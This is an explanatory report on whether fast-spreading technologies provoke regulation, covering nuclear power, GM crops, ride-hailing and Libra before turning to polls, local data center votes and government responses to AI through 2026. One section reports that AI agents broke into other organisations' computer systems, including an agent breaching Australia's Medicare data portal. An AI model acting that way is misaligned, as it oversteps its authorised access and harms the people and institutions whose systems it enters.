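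The collapse in reactor orders began about four years before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, so the accident cannot have caused it. Much of the explanation is economic. Inflation forced utilities to ask for higher prices, and state commissions responded by looking harder at what the utilities were spending on reactors. But opponents had also found ways to slow construction. In the Calvert Cliffs case of 1971, a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to review the environmental effects of each plant properly. Local groups sued over individual projects. In 1974 Congress split up the commission and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Davis finds that reactors ordered in the 1950s took an average of about 5 years to build, and those ordered in the 1970s took 14.

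Costs had started rising earlier. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a government estimate that costs rose 15 to 20 percent in the year to March 1968, though some of the causes affected coal and oil plants too. Part of the regulatory burden came from the boom itself. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3* reproduces a passage in which the commission's staff attributed their growing licensing workload in 1971 to the steady flow of new orders.

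The energy analyst Charles Komanoff argued in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that each new reactor adds to the chance of an accident somewhere in the country, so regulators have to make every reactor safer just to keep the national hazard rate constant. If every reactor on order in 1974 had been completed, the number of reactors would have risen from 54 to 251. At an unchanged risk per reactor, the hazard rate would have become 4.6 times as high, and regulators would have had to cut the risk per reactor by almost 80 percent to prevent that increase. Komanoff found that construction costs rose as the nuclear industry grew, as this explanation implies. Of all the evidence on nuclear power, this comes closest to showing that rapid expansion itself brings stricter rules.

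The accident at Three Mile Island injured nobody, but regulators responded quickly. Within weeks, they had reactors of the same make shut down for changes. By November 1980, about 19 months after the accident, a new rule on emergency planning was in force. Utilities had to change plants they had already half built. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, cites estimates that construction costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants completed after the accident.

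Researchers disagree about how much of this increase came from regulation. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* rejects the common explanation that American companies kept changing their designs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) partly supports that view, finding that costs rose even when companies built the same design repeatedly. In the design it studied most closely, 72 percent of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Safety rules contributed to these costs, but so did bad management, with workers at several plants losing much of their time waiting for tools and materials. The paper attributes about 30 percent of the increase in the cost of the containment building, the shell that keeps radioactive material in, from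 1976 to 2017 to safety inspections and similar interference on site. Other changes partly reflect safety too, so regulation's full share is probably larger.

Local opposition may also have mattered. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) links environmentalist politics in a state to higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. In the 1970s, many leading environmentalists preferred coal to nuclear power.

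Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, look at a later accident, the 1986 Chernobyl explosion in the Soviet Union. They compare 34 countries that have built reactors. After Chernobyl, the average democracy added roughly 0.7 to 1.2 fewer reactors a year than before, while the drop in other countries was at most 0.3. But these figures cover operating reactors rather than orders. American utilities were then finishing plants they had ordered more than a decade earlier, so the number of American reactors would have stopped growing around that time even without Chernobyl.

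Their evidence on lobbying is better suited to the question. After the accident, members of Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies voted against nuclear power more often, which had not been true before. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became more likely to speak against nuclear power. They did not speak more about other dangers to the public, so a general concern for safety doesn't explain the change. Organized rivals of nuclear power made use of the fear the accident caused.

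### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops spread faster than almost any farming technology before them, though mostly outside Europe. American farmers planted herbicide-tolerant soybeans on 7 percent of their soybean land in 1996 and 68 percent in 2001, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Genetically engineered soybean, cotton, and corn seeds have become widely adopted*. *More than a Food Fight*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that the worldwide area under GM crops grew from 4 million acres in 1996 to more than 100 million in 2000.

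The European Union had rules on biotechnology before the GM crop boom. The American Society of International Law's *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* dates the first to 1990, six years earlier. Tiberghien and Papic write that the EU began authorizing GM crops in 1996, in line with the United States, Canada and Japan, and that its officials had long treated biotechnology as an economic priority.

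Genetically modified (GM) crops arrived at a bad time. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. A few months later, soybeans began to arrive from America with GM and ordinary beans mixed together and unlabeled, so shoppers could not avoid the GM ones. INSEAD's *Monsanto and Genetically Modified Organisms* (2001) finds that the mad cow admission made it relatively easy for consumer groups and environmentalists to campaign against the new crops.

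Companies reacted before the EU did. Large supermarkets responded to the protests by removing GM ingredients from their own products, according to Murphy and Levidow's *Introduction*. In 1997, some countries began banning GM products that the EU had already approved. *Dispute Settlement*, a Canadian government chronology, records that EU approvals stopped in October 1998. In June 1999, ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would suspend new approvals until the EU adopted rules on labeling and tracing.

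Officials imposed this moratorium without a law, by ceasing to decide applications, and the EU later denied that it had existed. The WTO (2006), the body that settles trade disputes between countries, ruled that it had lasted from June 1999 to August 2003 and found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products in dispute. Howse and Horn, in *European Communities*, point out that individual countries banned products that the EU's own regulators had already found safe. They describe the moratorium as a political decision, made amid public distrust of both science and the industry.

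The EU's labeling and tracing rules for GM products took effect in April 2004, more than seven years after the first unlabeled shipments. In the meantime, American soy exports to Europe fell from $2.1 billion in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 1999, according to The Nation's *The Politics of Food*, though soybean prices also fell sharply over those years. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* reported that by the time of the ruling, the EU had decided on 10 applications and was reviewing over 30 more.

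The EU is only now loosening its GM crop rules for newer techniques such as gene editing. The European Union's *European Parliament adopts new rules genomic techniques plants* explains that plants with limited changes that ordinary breeding could also produce will no longer have to go through the process for GM crops. The exemption excludes herbicide tolerance, the trait that spread so quickly in 1996. The Irish Farmers Journal's *Gene-edited crops get closer to market* gives mid-2028 as the expected start date for the rules, almost 30 years after approvals stopped.

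### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA, the technique behind GM crops, dates from the early 1970s, when biologists learned to join genes from different species and copy them in bacteria. Some worried they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other prominent scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they all did.

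About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards matched to the danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into detailed guidelines in June 1976, almost two years after the letter. The guidelines bound laboratories that took federal money, but not private companies.

The public became involved only after that. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to pause the riskier experiments. A board of ordinary citizens studied the subject for months and recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra precautions, which the city made law in early 1977. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, but none passed. The expected diseases never appeared, and tests suggested that the weakened laboratory bacteria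 could not easily survive outside. Officials loosened the guidelines several times from 1978 on, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

This pause was close to the cautious start that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. It was also unusually easy to arrange, because only a few dozen laboratories did the work, most of them depended on the same governments for money, and hardly anyone had yet invested in a product. Genentech, the first major company in the field, was founded in April 1976, after the pause had ended.

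### Ride-hailing

Ride-hailing companies, by contrast, started without permission. In the summer of 2012, companies including Lyft began letting people in San Francisco drive passengers in their own cars without a taxi license. California's regulator ordered them to stop and fined Lyft, Uber and Sidecar $20,000 each that November. In September 2013 it legalized the service instead, with rules on insurance, background checks and driver training. By 2017 nearly every state had passed a law on ride-hailing, usually on terms the companies could accept.

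The legal scholars Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry call it regulatory entrepreneurship when a company makes changing the law part of its business plan. Such a company tries to grow too big to ban before officials can act, then asks its customers to lobby for it. Uber was in about 300 cities by mid-2015. That summer, New York's mayor proposed limiting its growth. Uber added a feature to its app that showed customers the long waits they could expect under the limit, and the mayor backed down.

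Rapid growth did not always protect ride-hailing companies from regulation. In 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, kept a fingerprinting requirement for drivers that Uber and Lyft had spent more than $8 million to defeat. Both companies left the city, then returned a year later after the state legislature overrode the rule. France, Germany and Spain stopped Uber's service with unlicensed drivers. New York capped the number of ride-hailing cars in August 2018, when the city had over 100,000 vehicles for hire, up from about 63,000 in 2015. By then, the price of a taxi license had fallen by more than three quarters and several indebted drivers had killed themselves.

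### Facebook's currency and the early internet

Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency, in June 2019 and planned to launch it the following year. The project had 28 founding partners, and Facebook had roughly 2.4 billion users to offer it to. On the day of the announcement, the chair of the US House committee that oversees banking asked for a halt. France's finance minister said in September that he would not allow Libra in Europe. In October, two senators warned Visa, Mastercard and Stripe that taking part would bring them closer scrutiny, and within days all three had left. The remaining partners redesigned the project and renamed it Diem, but never got the approval they needed. They sold what was left in January 2022.

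No government banned Libra, and under a strict definition there was no intervention, because officials made no binding rule. European rules for currencies of this kind began to apply in June 2024, five years after Libra was announced and more than two years after the project ended. The total value of Tether in circulation, a similar currency from a much smaller company, grew from about $4 billion at the start of 2020 to nearly $80 billion two years later, while the United States had no federal law for such currencies. Facebook, by contrast, had lost many politicians' trust over how it handled personal data, and it was big enough to make a private currency matter worldwide.

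The US government was friendlier to the early internet. About 14 percent of American adults used it in 1995 and about half in 2000. In May 1995, a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service that screened its users' messages, could be liable for a defamatory one. Congress responded within nine months with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. In 1997 the Clinton administration announced that private companies should lead the development of online commerce, and in 1998 Congress temporarily banned new taxes on internet access.

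The early internet alarmed many lawmakers, and in June 1995 the Senate voted 84 to 16 to make it a crime to show indecent material to children online. The ban became law together with Section 230, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1997. The internet stayed lightly regulated partly because Congress wanted it to grow and partly because the courts overturned the main attempt to restrict it.

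| Technology | Speed of rollout | Trigger | Response lag | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | 54 reactors running and 197 on order by 1974 | Three Mile Island, 1979, after years of lawsuits | Weeks for the first orders, 19 months for the emergency planning rule | Design changes and emergency plans |
| GM crops in Europe | 4 million to 100 million acres worldwide in four years, but few in Europe | Unlabeled imports soon after the mad cow scandal | About 2 years to the halt, over 7 to the labeling rules | Unofficial moratorium, then labeling and tracing |
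| Recombinant DNA in the US | A few dozen laboratories | Scientists' own warning, 1974 | About 2 years | Containment rules, loosened from 1978 |
| Ride-hailing in California | One city in 2010, about 300 worldwide by mid-2015 | Unlicensed drivers, 2012 | A little over a year | Legalization with conditions |
| Libra | Never launched | The announcement itself, 2019 | Same day for objections, 5 years for EU rules | Withdrawal under pressure |
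| Commercial internet in the US | 14 percent of adults to about half in five years | Court ruling on liability, 1995 | 9 months | Protection from lawsuits |

### Machines, riots and votes

Statistical studies can give better evidence than single cases on whether technology makes people angry. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) studies the Captain Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, the largest wave of unrest in English history, with more than 3,000 incidents. Farmers had been buying threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a farm laborer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive.

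Caprettini and Voth searched old newspapers and farm surveys for mentions of threshing machines and matched them to riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes without machines and 26.1 percent in parishes with them. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. To get around this, Caprettini and Voth compared parishes by soil, because early machines were profitable only for wheat and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830, though they had seen no less unrest than others before then.

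With this method, each additional machine led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in a simple comparison. The larger estimate is hard to take literally, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Newspapers mentioned few of the machines in use, and only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshers had appeared in the advertisements. Each recorded machine therefore probably represents many unrecorded ones. The evidence that the machines led to riots is much stronger than the evidence for how many riots each one caused.

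In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong, perhaps because workers could leave for jobs elsewhere. The link was stronger where landowners had fenced off common land that laborers had used for grazing their animals. A bad harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the riots. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compares the outbreak to a wildfire.

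The government sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The home secretary reprimanded some local magistrates for urging farmers to give up their machines. The government therefore responded to the violence by suppressing the rioters without restricting the technology. The riots may still have slowed the machines' spread. According to the 2017 working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, areas with riots adopted new technology and filed patents more slowly for decades.

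In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in American local labor markets where industrial robots had spread more. They used the spread of robots in Europe to separate the effect of the technology from local American conditions, and controlled for competition from imports. They estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if the use of robots had not increased in the years before the election. Trump won each of these states by less than one percentage point, so even a small effect could have changed the result.

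Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They used characteristics such as age and education to predict which job each voter would have held before robots arrived, because robots may already have pushed some voters into their current jobs. To measure each voter's exposure to robots, they combined this prediction with how easily a machine could do that job and how fast the country was adopting robots. More exposed voters were more likely to support the radical right.

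These studies measure unrest and votes, not regulation. The radical right in Europe campaigns mostly against immigration, and Trump promised fewer rules for business. Voters harmed by automation can therefore help elect governments that regulate technology less. None of this would count as backlash in the narrow sense of organized pressure to restrict a technology.

### Does speed predict intervention?

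Comparing places that used the same technology gives the clearest answer, because the technology cannot explain the difference. GM soybeans spread far faster in the United States, where the government kept approving new GM crops, than in Europe, which stopped approving them. France built 58 reactors in its main nuclear program. Pielke reports that the reactors in one large series took only 65 to 90 months each to build, while American plants by the late 1970s routinely took 150 to 200. France had large protests too, but its central government and state-owned utility gave opponents fewer chances to stop a plant during construction. In both comparisons, the place that moved faster intervened less. This may be partly because rules slow a technology down, but American soybean adoption was growing rapidly before Europe stopped approving GM crops.

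Threshing machines also fit the claim poorly because they spread slowly. Andrew Meikle invented the first one in 1786, and adoption picked up only after 1810. The riots came 44 years after the invention.

Visible harm predicts intervention somewhat better. The steamboat laws and the nuclear rules of 1980 followed disasters. But Libra had no users yet, the biologists at Asilomar feared a harm that never occurred, and Europe's regulators could not identify anyone made ill by GM food. People will accept restrictions against an imagined danger if the technology seems frightening enough or its promoters seem untrustworthy.

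People who know they stand to lose from a new technology, such as taxi owners or coal miners, have good reason to organize against it, but they often fail. American taxi owners lost their fight against ride-hailing almost everywhere for years, because millions of passengers liked the service and told politicians so. Rivals of nuclear power did better after Chernobyl, when much of the public was on their side.

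Consent seems to matter a great deal. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to estimate that people accept risks about 1,000 times as high from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those that others impose on them. The psychologist Paul Slovic, who asked people to rate dozens of hazards, reported in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that the demand for strict regulation rises most with dread, a cluster of features that includes being involuntary, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. Newness belongs to a separate cluster, which was much less closely related to the demand for regulation. Passengers chose to get into a stranger's car, but European shoppers could not choose whether their soybeans were genetically modified, partly because American farmers had adopted the modified kind so quickly that hardly anyone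 kept it separate from the conventional kind. Speed can provoke people indirectly, by removing a choice before they know they have it.

Whether developers needed the government's approval or money to start is a simpler factor that fits all six cases. Reactors, GM crops and a new currency needed official approval before anyone could use them, so governments could stop them by doing nothing. Biologists needed government money. Ride-hailing companies and websites either needed no permission or did not wait for it, so officials who wanted to stop them had to take a service away from people who already used it. If this is right, speed helps developers mainly when they can start without permission. But six cases are too few to test this idea, especially since it came from those same cases.

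### The cases nobody studies

Dickinson argues that new technologies regularly provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation, with examples that include the printing press, magazines and elevators. These examples are in the article because each faced a backlash at some point. Historians write about technologies that caused a fight, so a list like this leaves out the ones that people adopted quietly and cannot show how often new technologies provoke legislation.

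Looking only at cases where governments intervened can be misleading. Suppose that 60 of 100 new technologies spread quickly and 40 slowly, and that governments intervene against 12 of the fast ones and 8 of the slow ones. A historian who studies only the 20 interventions will find that most involved fast technologies and may conclude that speed provokes governments to intervene. But the intervention rate is 20 percent in both groups.

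Two other errors have the opposite effect, making speed look safer than it is. A list of fast technologies will omit any that governments stopped early, because those never spread. Developers may also slow down where they expect trouble, as some English farmers seem to have done with threshing machines. Ride-hailing companies, however, hurried because they expected rules, so in their case the threat of regulation caused the speed.

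A better study would start from a list of technologies chosen without knowledge of how governments responded, measure how fast each one spread in each country, and record any binding restrictions in the following twenty years. It could begin with the adoption figures that the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn have collected for about 100 technologies in more than 150 countries, going back two centuries. Their data would still leave out technologies like Libra, which never had any users.

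## How the public and governments have responded to fast AI progress

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI models have gone from answering questions to working for hours on their own. Companies have built data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI, fast enough to strain local power grids. By the end of 2026, most Americans thought AI was moving too fast, and voters in about two dozen towns had restricted data centers. But the White House had rejected a slowdown, and the European Union had postponed a large part of its AI law.

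### What Americans say about the pace

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026. In these polls, between 55 and 77 percent of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Too fast, slow down or stop | Democrats | Republicans |
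|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov | October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% | 82% | 59% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Quinnipiac | September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful AI, keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% | not published | not published |
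| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | Should companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Fox News | January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% | 64% | 54% |

Much of the 22-point spread probably comes from the wording of the questions. CBS and Quinnipiac polled adults about a week apart, and both offered stopping and slowing down as answers. But Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems and said that companies would wait until the systems' safety could be evaluated, which gives people a reason to support a delay and implies that it will end. In the Quinnipiac poll, 14 percent wanted to keep the current pace, compared with 37 percent in the CBS poll.

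In January Fox asked about the use of AI, and in October the Economist asked about its progress, so the difference between Fox's 59 percent and the Economist's 71 percent doesn't show that alarm surged.

The Economist has come closest to polling Americans repeatedly with the same question about AI's pace. In early May, 71 percent said AI was moving too fast (YouGov, 2026). About three weeks later, 65 percent said it was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026), and in October the figure was 71 percent again.

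The parties moved further apart, though. At the start of June, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By October, the shares were 82 and 59 percent. Between the two polls, President Donald Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, and Democrats began attacking his resistance to regulation. Some of the change may come from the sample, because the October poll covered registered voters, who tend to be more partisan than other adults.

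People want the government to act on AI but do not expect much from it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly less than half say the same about competing with China, Trump's main reason for not slowing AI down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in the same poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

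### Questions that pollsters have repeated

Pollsters can show a trend only by repeating a question over several years. The longest series, in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), covers whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) has a shorter series on whether AI does more harm than good, and Quinnipiac University (2026) has asked twice about jobs.

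| Share of US adults who say | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| The same, ages 18 to 29 (Pew) | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | | | 40% | | 31% | 39% |
| The same, ages 18 to 29 (Gallup) | | | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs within 20 years (Pew) | | | | 64% | | 71% |
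| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | | | | | 56% | 70% |

General concern about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT reached the public, but has hardly changed in the three years since, even though AI has improved enormously. This suggests that people don't simply grow more afraid as the technology gets better.

A Swiss survey found a similar shift around the release of ChatGPT. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,500 people in early 2022 and another 1,500 in the summer of 2023, asking both groups the same questions about decisions that AI might make or help with. The share of answers that called AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 percent, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18 to 26 percent. The surveys cannot show whether people were reacting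 to ChatGPT itself or to news about it, since the share of Swiss news stories mentioning AI grew rapidly in the same period.

The American average has stayed flat, but opinion has shifted in opposite directions among younger and older adults. Among adults under 30, the share who are more concerned than excited has risen by 13 points since 2023. Among people aged 50 to 64, it has fallen from 59 to 47 percent. Pew Research Center (2026) found that most adults under 30 use chatbots, and that about one in four Americans uses one every day. Familiarity with AI may be reassuring some people and alarming others.

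Worry about jobs has grown more clearly than worry about AI in general, and it has again grown most among the young. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent in two years. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of all adults who expect this rose by 14 points between April 2025 and March 2026. But YouGov (2026) found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026, when 63 percent expected fewer jobs, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

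### Data centers in the midterm campaign

While general concern about AI stayed level, data centers went from a local dispute to a national campaign issue within about a year. In a September 2025 poll cited by Fortune (2025), 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby. In April 2026, voters in Festus, Missouri, voted out every incumbent on the city council, largely because the council had approved a $6 billion data center. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) notes that the surrounding county had voted overwhelmingly for Republicans in 2024. In Indianapolis, someone fired more than a dozen bullets at the home of a council member who supported a data center project and left a note opposing data centers.

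By November, campaigns had spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, according to the Associated Press report *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (ABC News, 2026). Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one. Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security consultancy, found that of the 34 winning governors whose races the AP had called, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions and 12 supported bans or moratoriums.

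That doesn't mean opposition to data centers decided those elections, since if almost every candidate opposes them, almost every winner will too. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley began the campaign against a moratorium but came to support one under pressure from a Republican opponent. The count of governors who favor "stronger regulation" also covers a wide range of positions, since the term can mean a pause on construction or just making developers pay for their own power lines.

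The AP cautioned that data centers were not among the top issues for most voters. In an October NBC News poll, 3 percent of voters named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Half said AI was moving too fast, but AI as a whole ranked last among 13 issues voters cared about. An organization that wants AI to matter in elections commissioned the poll, which makes the low ranking more believable.

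In the exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), more than half of voters called data centers a major factor in their vote, and large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having one built in their community. This is compatible with the previous result, because voters can call several issues major factors but can name only one as the most important. Reason argues that data centers also added to the anger over prices that dominated the election, since voters' main complaint about them was the electricity bill. But Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. They may have been running in harder races, or their opponents may have taken the same position.

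Wealth from a new technology can also pay for resistance to rules. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes a network of political groups linked to Leading the Future, whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network spent millions of dollars but achieved little.

The most immediate consequences may come from Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's electricity prices and power plants. Democrats won two of its five seats in 2025, after a campaign about data centers and utility bills. They won a third in 2026, which gave them a majority for the first time since 1996.

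### How many towns restricted data centers

*Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026) gives the most reliable count, from the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Voters favored limits in every contest on November 3 except one in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected a review requirement for large developments. Montminy, who tracked the same votes for a lobbying firm, also counted 40 of 41 in *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

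Other published figures differ. Reason's article, from the day after the election, says opponents of data centers lost twice. *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026), from the advocacy group More Perfect Union, gives two inconsistent counts. It first says that all but one of 47 moratoriums passed, with eight still being counted, and later that 44 of 47 measures passed. The total of 47 makes sense for the whole year, because towns had held six votes before November, and voters favored limits in all six. But most of these measures were not moratoriums.

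The 40 victories for data center opponents produced 25 new binding limits. In 13 of the contests, voters defeated a measure that would have supported data centers or allowed one to be built. In the other 27, they approved restrictive measures, two of which were only advisory. The 25 binding measures were five full bans, twelve partial bans, three six-month moratoriums and five milder rules on zoning, voter approval and financial guarantees. Many of this year's bans apply only above 25 megawatts of peak demand, which exempts small data centers but covers the very large ones that AI companies want.

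Opponents of data centers chose where most of the local votes took place. Of the 38 measures Ballotpedia had counted by September, residents had put 31 on the ballot by petition. Towns that did not mind a data center mostly held no vote, so the local results are not a reliable measure of national opinion. Histories that cover only the technologies people fought over have the same problem. The exit polls, which do not, also show broad opposition.

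Organizing a whole state has proved harder. Campaigners in Ohio proposed a constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts, but did not collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July 1. No state voted on a statewide measure in 2026. Some governments have acted without a referendum. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) lists temporary halts to data center construction in New York State, San Francisco, the Canadian city of Hamilton and Thailand.

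### The agent incidents and Washington's response

In 2026, AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organizations' computer systems. One of these attacks, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, helped persuade Amodei to support a slowdown. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the Australian government heard about it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

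Accidents made it easier to pass rules on steamboats and reactors, and these incidents could do the same for AI. By December 2026, the American response was mainly inquiries and bills. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had begun its investigation over the summer and wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later in October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

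The FTC could do this without a new law because it already has the power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. That supports Dickinson's point that existing law covers much of what new technologies do. But an investigation restricts nobody until it ends in an order or a settlement, and consumer law is poorly suited to an agent that breaks into a foreign government's computers.

The most drastic proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, and systems with certain traits the bill treats as precursors. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the precursor traits are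 broad enough to cover systems already in use. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had also proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centers months before the summer's incidents.

Trump's tone on AI regulation changed more than his position. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", though he allowed that the government could add guardrails. In October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence. In early November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as the United States stayed well ahead of China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form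 of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

Companies reacted sooner than the government did, by pausing some of their own work. The incidents seem to have changed the behavior of agencies, companies and politicians who were already paying attention. But YouGov's figures from May and October suggest that public opinion on the pace of AI barely moved, even though OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack in August.

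### Rules that governments postponed or tried to block

Several governments loosened their rules on AI during these years, which suggests that fast progress does not reliably provoke regulation. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

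The House of Representatives and the White House have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025, the House passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order could not repeal state laws, and California's law on the most advanced models took effect a few weeks later. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

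The European Union acted early and then slowed down. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. Its different parts apply at different times:

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | unchanged |
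| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | not in the original law | December 2, 2026 |

The postponement came from an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates it to July 27, 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. Businesses had complained about the cost of compliance, and the bodies that write the technical standards were running late. So the delay was partly political, but it also shows that some safeguards take years however fast the technology moves. The first high-risk duties will now apply more than six and a half years after the Commission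 proposed the law and five years after ChatGPT came out.

The same amendment banned nudification apps, which create fake naked pictures of real people. Around New Year 2026, users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had filled the social network X with sexualized images of women and children. The ban took effect about eleven months later. So European lawmakers could act quickly on a specific harm with obvious victims, even in a law that gave companies more time on everything else.

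### What politicians propose in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A keyword search found AI or related technologies in 1.06 percent of speeches in 2023 and 1.70 percent in early 2026. The share of those speeches that dealt with work rose from 18 to 34 percent. These figures imply that speeches about AI and work roughly tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.2 to 0.6 percent, but remained rare.

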